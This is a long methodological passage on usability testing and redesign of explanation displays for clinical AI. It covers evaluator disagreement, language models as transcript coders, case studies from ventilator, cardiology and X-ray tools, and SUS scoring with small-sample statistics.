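| "SHAP value" is unfamiliar | 7 people | Low | Low once explained | Wording and display |

The problem confirmed to affect the most people ranks last. The full list should also include a workflow problem, since seven people found the what-if table slow to read and one pointed out that physicians have to decide quickly. Choosing a repair is a separate decision. The ratings are judgments, and the interviews included no tasks, so it is unknown whether any of these clinicians would have acted on a misreading. A session that asked them to choose a treatment could test this.

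### What two transcripts can support

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three explanations of a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care: SHAP, a decision tree built around the individual patient (AraucanaXAI), and a Bayesian network, a separate model that displays how the variables depend on one another. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each rated ten cases in a questionnaire. One clinician from each specialty thought aloud while doing so.

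Software transcribed these two sessions with time stamps, and the researchers proofread the text and marked where each explanation began and ended. Both clinicians averaged 17 seconds on SHAP, between 20 and 30 on the network and over 30 on the tree. The emergency physician liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts he used in his head. The infectious disease specialist missed being able to see the patient.

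Two transcripts can show that a reaction exists and suggest a reason for it, but they cannot show that it is typical of a specialty. These two clinicians also differed in gender and in their attitude to AI, so any difference between them has several possible explanations. For the emergency physician, the difference in time between SHAP and the other two explanations was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated measurements of one person, so the result does not generalize to other emergency physicians. The times are also hard to interpret, since clinicians may look at a chart briefly because it is easy or because they have given up on it. Bergomi and colleagues report that clinicians often skipped the network.

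The questionnaires cover more people, but the percentages still come from small groups. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of ratings and emergency physicians in 44%, with each figure based on 50 ratings from five people.

The clinicians may have relied too much on the AI. Each saw ten AI predictions, five of which were wrong, meaning they differed from what happened to the patient during the pandemic. Both interviewees agreed with nine of the ten, so each accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. Agreement averaged 86% across all ten clinicians, so together they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions. However, many of these cases were probably borderline, and a patient whom doctors sent home might reasonably have stayed in hospital. The clinicians also gave no decision of their own before they saw the AI's, so the study doesn't show whether the AI changed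 their minds.

### Why two analysts write different lists

Evaluators can find different problems in the same recordings, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four recorded sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one. Each evaluator also picked the ten most severe problems, and no problem was on all four of these lists.

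The usual measure of agreement between analysts is any-two agreement, the number of problems two analysts both found divided by the number of distinct problems they found in total. If one analyst lists 10 problems, the other lists 8, and 5 are on both lists, they found 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 distinct problems, and agreement is 5/13, or 38%. With more than two analysts, the team averages the figure over all pairs.

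*The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found that average agreement between any two evaluators on a system's usability problems ranged from 5% to 65%. Both experienced evaluators and novices disagreed. The review attributes the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. In Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, median agreement across 33 results was 27%, but it was 59% where evaluators had watched the same participants.

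Some of the disagreement arises only when someone compares the lists. If the two analysts above decide that "doesn't know what a SHAP value is" and "axis label unclear" are the same problem, they share 6 of 12 problems, and agreement rises from 38% to 50%. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators and 10 experts match problems from the same tests, and found that they disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar.

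All of this can happen even when agreement on codes is high. Haas and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815 and Kibria and colleagues a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, both respectable values on measures that correct for chance. But they measure only whether two people put remarks into the same categories, which is easier than agreeing on what is wrong with an interface.

A second analyst is worth the time. Capra had 44 evaluators watch the same ten-minute recording, and on average each found 22% of all the problems and 34% of the severe ones. In a simulation, adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems found by 34%. The two analysts should work independently, then check every item against the recording and keep those it supports, even if only one of them noticed the problem. In the 1998 study, 4 of the 11 problems that more than one evaluator considered severe had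 been detected by only one or two evaluators.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can read a transcript in seconds, so it is an obvious candidate for the second analyst. The evidence so far comes from related tasks, not from usability sessions with clinicians.

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used seven models, now old, to code transcripts of people solving problems aloud. All seven agreed with human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. In *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education*, a study of nursing dialogues, two newer models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.742, close to the 0.770 between two nursing experts on a different sample. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

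Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*. Three AI tools and two human analysts applied ten fixed codes to a focus group with seven patients and members of the public, with an expert panel's coding as the standard. The tools agreed with the panel 93.5% of the time, and the humans agreed with it 92.7% of the time. These figures are high largely because the codes applied to only 7.8% of the possible places, so a coder who never assigned any would have scored about 92%. The tools did about as well as the humans, but both missed most of the codes the panel had assigned, with the tools finding 30% and the humans 34%.

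When the tools developed their own codes, only 1.2% of the passages they cited failed to support the code. The total error rate was 12.4%, largely because the tools coded the researchers' speech as if it came from participants. In a usability transcript, that mistake could turn a moderator's leading question into a finding. The tools were also weaker when meaning was implied, and people who misread a chart often reveal it only indirectly in what they say.

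Models may also apply a looser standard for what counts as a problem. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026), a model found most of the app reviews that concerned usability, but it flagged more reviews than human raters did and made errors in unexpected places. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) had GPT-4o evaluate 30 websites three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but not about how severe it was.

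After the analysts have written their own lists of problems, a team can use a model to search for what they missed. Every item the model adds should come with a quotation, a speaker and a time, so that someone can check it against the recording. The recording also shows what the transcript leaves out, such as which bar the nurse was pointing to. Clinicians should still rate the severity of each problem, because it depends on what could happen to the patient.

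## Deciding what to change in the interface

Ranking the problems helps a team decide what to fix first, but not how to fix it. Suppose three of five nurses think the red bar for age means an abnormal result, and one suggests leaving age off the chart. That would prevent the misreading, but the 71-year-old woman's bars would no longer add up to 32%, and nobody could see that the model uses her age. The nurses need to be able to tell "raises the risk" from "abnormal", and a neutral color for the bars would let them do that while keeping the chart complete.

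### From a proposal to a need

GDS's *Understanding the problem is key to fixing it* (2016), a post on the British government's user research blog, quotes a definition by the researcher Tomer Sharon: "A need is a necessity arising from a problem." On this definition, a participant's proposal is evidence that a need exists. The team still has to work out what the need is and choose a way to meet it, for example like this:

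1. Record the behavior and the proposal separately. A resident looked for the reason behind a score for 40 seconds, never found the second screen, and said the whole chart should be on the front page.
2. State the need without naming a solution. Residents need to find the main reason for a score within a few seconds.
3. List several ways to meet it. The front page could show the whole chart, a single line such as "mainly fast breathing and low oxygen", or a more visible button.
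4. Check what else each one would change. The whole chart would crowd out the vital signs, the single line would leave out whatever lowers the risk, and the button would still cost a click.
5. Choose one, and write down what the next participants should be able to do if it works.

Some of the 14 designers in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) also turned vague needs into concrete functions. For example, the need to understand why the AI disagrees with the clinician became a comparison of the clinician's reasoning with the AI's.

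In *Users Are Not Good Designers*, Bailey (2005) cites evidence for treating users' design proposals with caution. Drawing on a research review by Sari Kujala, he concludes that involving users makes a system's requirements more accurate, but he finds little evidence that close user involvement in design decisions makes systems more effective or efficient. He advises teams to watch where and why people have trouble instead of collecting their ideas for solutions. Most of this research is correlational and concerns ordinary software. Clinicians, however, often know better than designers what information a decision requires, so a request to show a patient's oxygen flow next to the saturation may well be worth adding unchanged.

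Proposed changes can also be useful when they don't solve the problem they were meant to address. In *Input from usability evaluation in the form of problems and redesigns* (Frøkjær and Hornbæk, 2004), students evaluated a Danish job website and gave its developers both problem descriptions and redesigns. The developers already knew most of the problems but found new ideas in the redesigns, and they wanted to receive both. One developer remembered a proposal as "the right solution, but the wrong rationale". The students were studying system design and had around ten hours to work on their proposals, so a clinician's passing remark will usually need more development.

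### Redesigning a heart attack prediction

*Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) describes one full cycle of prototype, user test and redesign. The model, a neural network called Doctor AI, predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from the diagnosis codes of past visits. Another method, Doctor XAI, explains each prediction with a rule. It finds the most similar past patients, generates artificial variants of them, and fits a small decision tree to the network's predictions for those variants. The branches that apply to the current patient make up the rule.

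The researchers checked the method before involving users. With the ten most similar patients, the trees matched the network with an average fidelity of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30, this fell to 0.86 because the tree had to cover patients less like the current one.

The raw rules were hard to read because they compared numbers that encode when a diagnosis appeared, with 0.5 for the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, and so on. So the software turned each rule into a sentence. For one patient, the explanation was that angioplasty (a procedure to open a blocked artery) and narrowed heart arteries had each appeared at least once in the last two visits, that diabetic nerve damage had not appeared in the last one, and that the prediction was therefore a heart attack.

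This translation is slightly looser than the rule, which requires a value above 0.3125 for angioplasty. A patient who had that code only in the second-to-last visit would have a value of 0.25 and not meet the rule, but the translation would still fit that patient. Rewording an explanation can change its meaning, so someone who knows the method should check the new wording.

The first screen showed every past diagnosis as a dot, with one row per diagnosis and one column per visit. Blue dots marked the diagnoses that mattered for the prediction, yellow dots marked absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and gray dots marked the rest. The sentence appeared beside the chart.

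To test it, the researchers recruited 45 healthcare workers through an online platform and analyzed the answers of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated the chance of a heart attack for two patients, first from the patient's history and again after seeing the AI's suggestion. One suggestion came with the explanation and the other without, in random order. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the AI:

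weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

The AI's estimate always counted as 100%, so a nurse who went from 40% to 60% moved 20 of the 60 points toward it, a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it (p = 0.003). Confidence, stated trust and intention to use the system did not differ significantly. The AI was right about every patient, so the test could not show whether the explanation would also move people toward a wrong prediction.

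The redesign came from the participants' written comments about the two screens.

| Complaint | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Too much information, which slowed decisions | The first screen shows only patients' names and risks, with the rest on request | Users have to find the deeper screens |
| Confusing diagnosis codes | Disease names replace them, and a code appears only when the user points at a dot in the last view | Little |
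| Not enough plain language | The sentence comes before the dots | The sentence is looser than the rule |
| Missing clinical information | Basic demographics come early, and the full history of diagnoses is the last step | Test results, symptoms, family history, time between visits |
| No sign of how reliable the AI is | None | The whole need |

A doctor now starts with a list of patients, with those at high risk marked in yellow. One button opens a patient's demographics, another opens the sentence, and a third shows only the dots that mattered for the prediction. The complete history comes last. This approach, called progressive disclosure, let the team respond both to people who wanted less on the screen and to people who wanted more. Many participants also feared that AI would replace them, which changes to the interface cannot fix.

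One participant proposed listing only the codes relevant to a cardiovascular diagnosis. Following this suggestion literally could have removed diabetic nerve damage from the example, even though the rule uses it. Showing only the dots that influenced the model's output also reduces clutter, without hiding part of the explanation.

Panigutti and colleagues left out the AI's uncertainty because neither the network nor the explanation method provided it. However, one participant they quote asked for something simpler, a success rate. The team could have calculated one for heart attacks from its 8,739 test patients.

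The main weakness of this cycle is that the researchers learned what participants disliked without seeing where they got stuck. Comments such as "simplify" do not show what to remove. The new screens are also designed for a doctor, while most participants were nurses. Ten team members without a medical background then judged both versions against general usability principles and found the new one clearer and easier to use.

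### Seventeen ideas for a ventilator display

In the German ventilator project, Jung and colleagues made their biggest cut before they built the prototype. They gave future users a questionnaire with rough sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and kept the five that users preferred. Users wanted the certainty and the input warning right next to the recommendation, so these went on the first level of the display and the other three on the second. Space was limited because the display was meant for a tablet beside the ventilation monitor.

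The researchers drew two or three versions of each second-level explanation. The physicians chose the fullest list of inputs, which gave each value and when it was measured, while the nurses chose the shortest, which only marked each input as available or missing. Both groups preferred a feature importance chart with just seven bars. The nurses mostly agreed that this chart was attractive and easy to understand, but tended to disagree that it suited their daily work, so making it clearer would probably not have changed their view.

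The nurses still wanted some detail. When the system warned about an unusual input, they wanted to see the exact value, mark the warning as seen, and correct the value if it was wrong. The physicians considered the exact value unimportant. The nurses seem to have objected to detail they could not act on, which is more useful for a designer to know than a general preference for simple displays.

The rules were one of the five ideas that users picked from the sketches, but the physicians rejected them in the prototype. The group correctly described what the rules showed. Three of the four physicians rated them as easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, yet all four rated them unsuitable for clinical practice. One wrote that they gave a "false" sense of being able to understand the model. The researchers then left the rules out of the nurses' session.

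These are preferences from moderated group discussions, not observations from think-aloud sessions. The discussions included no patient cases, so nobody had to use the display to choose a ventilator setting. The physicians had also helped develop the system, which may have made them more alert to what the rules left out.

Jung and colleagues plan to give every explanation a simpler default version, with more detail on request. They also want to put more work into the first level, for which they had drawn no alternatives. The physicians suggested smaller changes, such as renaming the "outlier warning" an "input warning", because clinicians may take an outlier to be an abnormal result. They also suggested removing the numbers from the axis of the feature importance chart, since the relative lengths of the bars mattered more to them. The researchers intend to compare the chart without numbers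 to other versions before adopting it, which is sensible because removing the numbers could make small differences look important.

### Requests that recur and requests that conflict

A team with eight participants can check whether other studies found the same needs. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff think of such systems. Six studies supported simple plots that users can read at a glance, five supported avoiding complex or multi-page displays, four supported giving more detail on request, and four supported showing clinical context, such as laboratory results, beside the explanation. Four reported trouble with SHAP plots or values. Similarly, the German cardiologists liked the bars but did not know what a SHAP value was.

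Several of these requests came up in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Shulha and colleagues' 2024 study of a chest X-ray tool. Their first version gave the X-ray the most prominent position. Two clinicians objected that this went against how they assess patients, because they needed the clinical background to judge the prediction, so the team reversed the layout. The clinicians also asked for a switch to turn off the colored overlay, so they could compare it with the lung underneath, and for a side-by-side view of several X-rays. The team built both features, and the five physicians who tried the interactive version liked them.

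To reduce clutter, Shulha and colleagues hid the patches that lowered the severity score. They showed only the strongest of the rest, enough to explain 90% of the score. Showing a fixed number, such as the top three, could have left out patches that mattered just as much. But when an interface hides everything that lowers a score, the parts it shows can add up to more than the score. If the woman's chart hid the −2 for heart rate, the ward average and the remaining bars would add up to 34% instead of 32%.

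To meet the request for clinical context, the interface showed vital signs and laboratory values on the same screen as the severity score. Physicians then assumed that the model had used them, even though pop-up notes on the screen explained that it used only the X-ray.

Other requests conflict, sometimes within the same review.

| Design question | Some clinicians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| How much should users learn about the model? | Only what lies behind the output (two studies) | Also how the model works overall (some participants in two studies) |
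| Do similar past patients help? | They confused most of the oncologists in Madrid | Two participants in another study found them very informative |
| Words or graphics? | Panigutti and colleagues' participants asked for more text | Participants in two reviewed studies preferred tables or graphs to paragraphs |
| Should users be able to customize the display? | Yes, including how sensitive the alerts are | Color thresholds should be the same everywhere |

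Before choosing a side, the team should find out whether the two groups wanted different things. They may not disagree about text, since a clinician can want one plain sentence and still dislike paragraphs. The team could let users rearrange the screen but not change the color thresholds. How much information clinicians want about the model may depend on their background. In one reviewed study, staff who knew more about predictive modeling wanted more of this information. The results on showing similar patients come from different tools and diseases, so a new team would have to test such examples itself.

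The number of studies that report a request does not show how many clinicians share it or whether granting it helps. Some of the recommendations are based on a single study, and Van Dort and colleagues call them preliminary. The review includes the lung cancer, pediatric intensive care and chest X-ray studies, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm their findings.

### Removing an explanation

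The ventilator physicians worried about what inexperienced users might learn from the rules. Because the rules were easy to understand, users would be more likely to remember and apply them, including any that were wrong. The physicians also objected that the rules made the system look simpler than it was, and that a note saying the rules were approximate would take up even more space and attention.

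Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, got the opposite reaction to a similar format when they worked with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery. In one phase, four perfusionists saw a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual, and preferred the tree. One said, "It allows me to construct my own decision making as well." The researchers then highlighted the relevant path in color and made the trees available for review after the operation.

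The two studies differ in profession, task and the alternatives offered, but the most important difference may be where the rules came from. Seelam and colleagues had no AI model. Clinical experts on the team wrote the recommendations and the trees by hand, so there was no hidden calculation that a tree could misrepresent. The ventilator rules, by contrast, would only approximate a complex model. If software extracted the perfusionists' trees from a neural network, the display could look the same but be much less reliable.

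Leaving the rules off the ventilator display was a reasonable precaution, but the team based the decision on what four well-informed physicians feared would happen to less experienced colleagues. The team could have tested this fear by choosing a patient for whom the simplified rule and the model disagree, showing junior staff the rule, and asking them what the system would recommend. Answers that followed the rule would have shown that the physicians were right. Four nurses were already available for a session, and the question would have taken a few minutes.

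Designers can also move an explanation to another setting, since a chart that clinicians have no time to read at the bedside may still be valuable in a case review. The ventilator physicians thought a history of feature importance would be useful for research but not for daily work, and the perfusionists saw explanations as a debriefing tool.

### Different displays for different roles

The ventilator project gave everyone the same two-level display. Building a separate display for each role might fit each job better, but the team would have more to build and test, and people caring for the same patient would see different things. A nurse who phones the resident about the woman's 32% risk cannot discuss the oxygen bar if it appears only on the resident's screen.

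The main risk with two levels is that some people never open the second. Jung and colleagues expect this of nurses and warn that information nurses need should not appear only on that level. The age of a measurement is an example. In the prototype, only the fullest version of the input list highlighted outdated values, and the nurses did not choose that version. One of them thought users should be able to assume that the system considers only the latest blood gas results, which show how well the lungs are working. If the system might use older results, a nurse has to know before changing the ventilator settings, so the warning belongs on the first level.

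Profession is also only a rough guide to what someone needs, so setting the default view by task is probably better. Someone deciding whether to call for help needs the score, any warnings and the main reason, while someone choosing a treatment may need to check every input. If anyone can open the second level, a wrong guess about a role means one extra click for that person.

### Refusing a popular request

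Clinicians in eight of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed wanted information they could act on. Some asked for the factors they could change, and one dismissed a history of hypertension because nobody could do anything about it. The oncologists wanted the same thing when they asked for a what-if calculator.

A designer could easily hide age and medical history and show only treatments and measurements, but most of the models were not designed to predict what an intervention would do. Suppose doctors on the woman's ward give high-flow oxygen mainly to the sickest patients. The model may learn that patients who receive it are more likely to need intensive care, and the chart may show "high-flow oxygen: +6". Under the heading "factors you can change", this would look like advice to turn the oxygen off.

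A small note that the factors are not causes would probably not make such a list safe. In the chest X-ray study, pop-up notes failed to prevent a much simpler misunderstanding. The request's popularity does show that many clinicians look at a score and wonder what to do next. The display can help in other ways, such as by linking a high score to the ward's existing protocol for calling the intensive care team, or by reminding the nurse to check that the oxygen sensor is on properly. If clinicians need to compare treatments, the team needs a model that estimates treatment effects, preferably with data from randomized trials. Building that model is a separate project, and the team should tell clinicians so instead of offering a display that only appears to estimate those effects.

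### When to repair the model

Changing the interface cannot meet some needs because the model does not produce the necessary information. One participant in Panigutti and colleagues' study wanted to know how likely a heart attack was within a stated time. Their version of the network ignored the time between visits and predicted only the diagnoses at the next visit, so the interface could not show this probability. For a similar reason, it could not show the uncertainty about an individual patient. Until the modeling team can add such information, designers should state on the screen that it is not available.

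The misunderstanding about the chest X-ray score could be fixed in either place. On the screen, the designer could put the score and the image in one frame labeled "calculated from the X-ray alone" and put the vital signs in a separate panel. This is a stronger fix than a pop-up note, which works only for people who open and read it. DiMe's *Human factors considerations*, a summary of FDA advice, likewise ranks safe design and protective measures above instructions and training.

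The other possibility is to give the model the vital signs and laboratory values that physicians thought it was using. Some physicians doubted that an X-ray alone could predict as well as several kinds of data, and Shulha and colleagues suggest comparing models built each way. If the added data improve the predictions, the physicians' mistake will have helped reveal a real weakness in the X-ray model; otherwise, it is enough to make the screen clearer.

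Implausible explanations need the most care, because the fault may lie in the explanation method or in the model. When the highlighted patches did not look diseased, Shulha and colleagues adjusted the method's settings to fit the model's output more closely, and the patches also became more intuitive. Fitting the model is the right goal, because a team that adjusts an explanation only until clinicians find it convincing could hide the model's reliance on the wrong part of the image. Shulha and colleagues acknowledge that, even after the adjustment, they do not know how accurately the explanation reflects the prediction.

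If the model does rely on the wrong areas, it needs retraining. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) suggests rewarding a model during training when the areas it focuses on overlap with those experts have outlined. The developers should then check that the predictions depend on the outlined areas, for instance by covering them and seeing whether the output changes. The usability team will also need new patient cases, because the retrained model may make different mistakes.

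## Testing whether the redesign is better

Three of five nurses took the red bar for age to mean an abnormal result, so the team made all the bars a neutral color. The team now has to test whether nurses still misread the chart and whether the new color causes other problems. A test with five more nurses may well show that the problem is still there. If none of them misreads the chart, that is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem is gone.

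### Repeating the tasks that failed

The nurses in the retest should repeat the tasks that went wrong before, with the same instructions and the success criterion the team wrote down when it chose the change. If the moderator helps more than last time or picks an easier patient, the success rate can rise even if the display is no better. Any nurse who has already seen the 71-year-old woman's chart needs a different patient whose chart is difficult in the same way.

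The retest should also include tasks that went well in the first round, because a fix can break something else. With neutral bars, nurses may find it harder to tell what raises the risk from what lowers it. Fixing one problem can also expose another. For example, a resident who never found the second screen in the first round may now find it and misread it.

If the team makes several changes at once and the results improve, it won't know which change helped. That is usually acceptable in a formative study. If the results get worse, the team may have to test the changes one at a time.

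### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose the display still confuses 30% of nurses, and the team's changes don't reduce that rate. If each round tests five nurses, all five will succeed 17% of the time (0.7^5), and the chance of at least one perfect round in four is 52%. A team that keeps testing until everyone succeeds could easily stop because of luck.

Any two given rounds would both be perfect only 3% of the time, so requiring a second good round with new participants helps. For the risk display, the team could agree to stop after two consecutive rounds in which nobody makes an error that could seriously harm a patient and at least four of five people complete each repaired task without help. Every participant has to see the cases most likely to provoke those errors, such as the patient whose score falls after an opioid.

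The team should also set a maximum number of rounds, perhaps four, and decide what to do if serious errors persist, such as removing the explanation or going back to the requirements. Teams often stop because they run out of time or money. A paper should report this as the reason, since stopping for it doesn't show that the display is ready.

### New or returning participants

People who took part in the first round can compare the two versions and tell the team whether a change meets the need they had in mind. They are also easier to recruit. Because each person rates both versions, differences between strict and generous raters cancel out.

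Clinicians who tested the earlier chart have learned how it works, so a nurse who now knows that red did not mean "abnormal" will read the new chart correctly whatever its color. Someone who proposed a change may also like it because it was their idea. Familiarity can affect ratings too. *The Effect of Experience on System Usability Scale Ratings*, which used data from 262 users of oilfield software, is among the studies linking more experience with a product to higher scores.

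Experience with a system does not remove every usability problem. Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage (2010) tested an electronic patient record with nurses when a large hospital introduced it, and again after the nurses had used it daily for 15 months. They concluded in *A longitudinal study of usability in health care* that "time does not heal" poor design. A team should therefore not dismiss a problem by assuming that staff will get used to the display.

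New participants are a better test of whether a fix works than returning ones, because most future users will not have seen the old display. One or two returning participants can also join each round, provided the team reports their results separately.

### Scoring the System Usability Scale

Many teams compare versions with the System Usability Scale (SUS). After using a system, participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", and the even-numbered ones are negative. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, give the scoring rule:

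1. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the rating.
2. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the rating from 5.
3. Add up the ten results, each between 0 and 4, and multiply the sum by 2.5.

If a nurse gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2, each of the ten statements contributes 3 points, and her score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. This is somewhat above the usual benchmark, an average of 68 with a standard deviation of 12.5, from 446 studies of many kinds of product. The score is not a percentage, so 75 does not mean that she found the display 75% usable. On a common grading scale, a score of about 81 puts a product in the top tenth.

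Hyzy and colleagues checked the benchmark against 117 published scores for health apps. The average was 76.6, but fitness apps made up more than half of the sample and scored unusually high. Without them, the average was 68.05, almost exactly the benchmark. First-aid apps averaged only 61. The reviewers warn that researchers may be more likely to publish good scores, and many of the scores came from very small samples. An explanation display for intensive care also has little in common with most of these apps, so the benchmark is a rough guide at best.

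The first statement is awkward for a tool that clinicians need only in emergencies, since a nurse may reasonably hope not to use it often. A team can drop it and multiply the remaining sum by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In a large set of questionnaires, dropping any one statement changed the average score by less than one point.

A more serious limitation is that no SUS statement covers whether the output is correct or whether the user understood it, so a nurse who confidently misreads every bar could still give the display a score of 90. *Design and validation of a new Healthcare Systems Usability Scale (HSUS)* adds that the SUS evaluates the interface without considering the clinical work around it.

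### What five people can establish

The 95% confidence interval for an average score is the sample mean plus or minus t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of participants and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For five people, t is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 15 gives a margin of 2.78 × 15 / √5, or about 19 points. If their average score is 75, the interval runs from 56 to 94, a range that includes both poor and excellent products.

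The formula also works badly near the top of the scale. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* reports scores of 82.5, 82.5, 95, 97.5 and 100 from five people, with a mean of 91.5 and an interval from 81.1 to 101.9. The maximum score is 100, so the upper limit is impossible. With a sample this small, the individual scores are more informative than the mean.

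Success rates are just as uncertain. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. At that rate, all five attempts would succeed about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95% interval.

| Participants | Margin for the mean SUS score (standard deviation 15) | Lowest true success rate compatible with everyone succeeding |
|---|---|---|
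| 5 | ±19 points | 48% |
| 10 | ±11 points | 69% |
| 15 | ±8 points | 78% |
| 30 | ±6 points | 88% |
| 60 | ±4 points | 94% |

When different people rate each version, the difference between the two average SUS scores includes the uncertainty of both averages. With five people in each round and a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error for that difference is about 22 points. If the same five people rate both versions and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 8, the margin falls to about 10 points.

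When each result is a success or a failure, a team can use an exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly and so remains valid for tiny samples. Suppose three of five nurses misread the red bars and none of five new nurses misreads the neutral ones. If the color made no difference, any three of the ten nurses could have been the ones who misread the bars, which gives 120 possible combinations. In 10 of these, all three are in the first group, and in another 10, all three are in the second. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance 17% of the time (p = 0.17).

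When the same people use both versions, only those who succeed with one and fail with the other count toward the test. In the Tartu study by Barbu and colleagues, four of five participants named a patient's own top factor in the chat, and none did so on the dashboard, so only those four count. If the interfaces were equally good, each of the four would be as likely to succeed only with the chat as only with the dashboard. The probability that all four would succeed with the same interface is then 2 × (1/2)^4, so p = 0.125.

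Even if all five had favored the chat, p would have been 0.0625, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This test needs at least six people to reach that threshold, and with six, all must differ in the same direction (p = 0.03). The test also assumes that the two tasks were comparable, but the Tartu tasks used different patients.

The team can still keep the neutral bars. The change took little effort, the first round gave a plausible reason for it, and nobody in the second round made the old mistake. A p-value of 0.17 does not show that the colors are equally good, but the evidence is too weak to publish a claim that neutral bars prevent misreading.

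### Two tools in their second cycle

Two recent projects published results from both of their test cycles. Both show how a usability score can mislead a team deciding whether its redesign worked, although neither studied explanations.

In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Vinet, Dillenbourg and colleagues (2026) describe a web tool they built for speech-language pathologists who assess dysarthria, a speech disorder that often follows a stroke. The tool transcribes a recording of the patient reading aloud, compares the transcript with the original text, and calculates an intelligibility score from the share of wrong words.

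In the first cycle, eight pathologists gave the tool an average SUS score of 88.4, which the paper calls excellent. They rated its visual design at 4.88 out of 5 but the accuracy of its main output, the intelligibility score, at only 3.13. Vinet and colleagues attribute the low rating to a bug in the comparison of the two texts, which made the tool miss words that patients had spoken clearly. The SUS score alone would not have revealed this problem.

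After 14 priority fixes and improvements, the SUS score in the second cycle was 91.7. But the published ratings from that cycle leave out the accuracy question, so we can't tell whether users now trusted the intelligibility score. One participant asked to hear the recording on the results page, especially to check how the transcription lined up with the text. Distrust of the score was the most important complaint in the first cycle, so the second should have asked about it first.

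The increase of 3.3 points is also too small to interpret. If five people took part, as reported in the results section, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +9. The abstract gives the number as four, but neither number fits the reported mean of 91.7. Individual SUS scores come in steps of 2.5, so the closest possible means are 91.5 and 92.0 for five complete questionnaires, and 91.25 and 91.875 for four. Some answers may have been missing. The second group was also less experienced, averaging 4.3 years in practice compared with 7.6 in the first.

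The other project concerns a robot that a physician controls remotely. *User-centered design of graphical user interfaces for telemedical robotic systems* (Kolb, Kautt and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of screens for ultrasound examinations and for an emergency procedure that releases trapped air from the chest with a needle. Eighteen physicians rated a static prototype, and nine rated a working version after a redesign.

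| Use | Static prototype (18 physicians) | Working version (9 physicians) | Change, with 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 73.75 | 67.50 | −6 (−23 to +10) | 0.42 |
| Needle procedure | 68.19 | 76.94 | +9 (−4 to +22) | 0.18 |

Kolb and colleagues suggest that the ultrasound score fell because the working version required more interaction and exposed system states that the static version had hidden. This is plausible because in *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability*, people who judged products from a video or before using them gave higher SUS scores than people who used them in a laboratory. A mock-up's score is therefore not a reliable baseline for working software.

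The score for the needle procedure rose despite the same move to working software. Chance could also explain the drop in the ultrasound score. One physician rated the ultrasound screens below 30, while the other eight must have averaged at least 72.5, so this one person accounts for most of the drop. Eye tracking showed no sign that the physician was confused, and their search times improved with practice. The researchers did not record which physicians took part in both phases, so they could not compare each person's two ratings. An anonymous code on each questionnaire would have made this possible.

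The most useful finding of the second cycle came from observing physicians. The screen showed when control passed between the robot and the physician, but physicians had no consistent pattern of looking at the status area, and some moved the joystick to find out whether they were in control. This uncertainty matters more than a change of six or nine points on a questionnaire because the robot puts a needle into a patient's chest.

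Studies of explanation interfaces use the SUS in the same way. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a display that uses SHAP and a written report to explain signs of cognitive impairment in a patient's speech. Five physicians gave it an average of 82, which the paper presents as a sign of "high potential for clinical workflow integration". The paper gives no standard deviation, but if it was 15, the true average could be as low as 63. Even a precise 82 would show only that physicians found the display easy to use in a test session, which is weak evidence that it would fit into a working day.

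### When a controlled comparison is worth its cost

A team with two workable explanation formats can test which is better in a controlled comparison. The predictions are the same in both formats, and the researchers randomize either which format each clinician sees or the order in which each clinician sees both. Detecting a difference of 10 SUS points with 80% probability would take about 37 people in each of two groups, assuming a standard deviation of 15. If everyone used both formats and the differences between each person's two scores also had a standard deviation of 15, 20 people would be enough.

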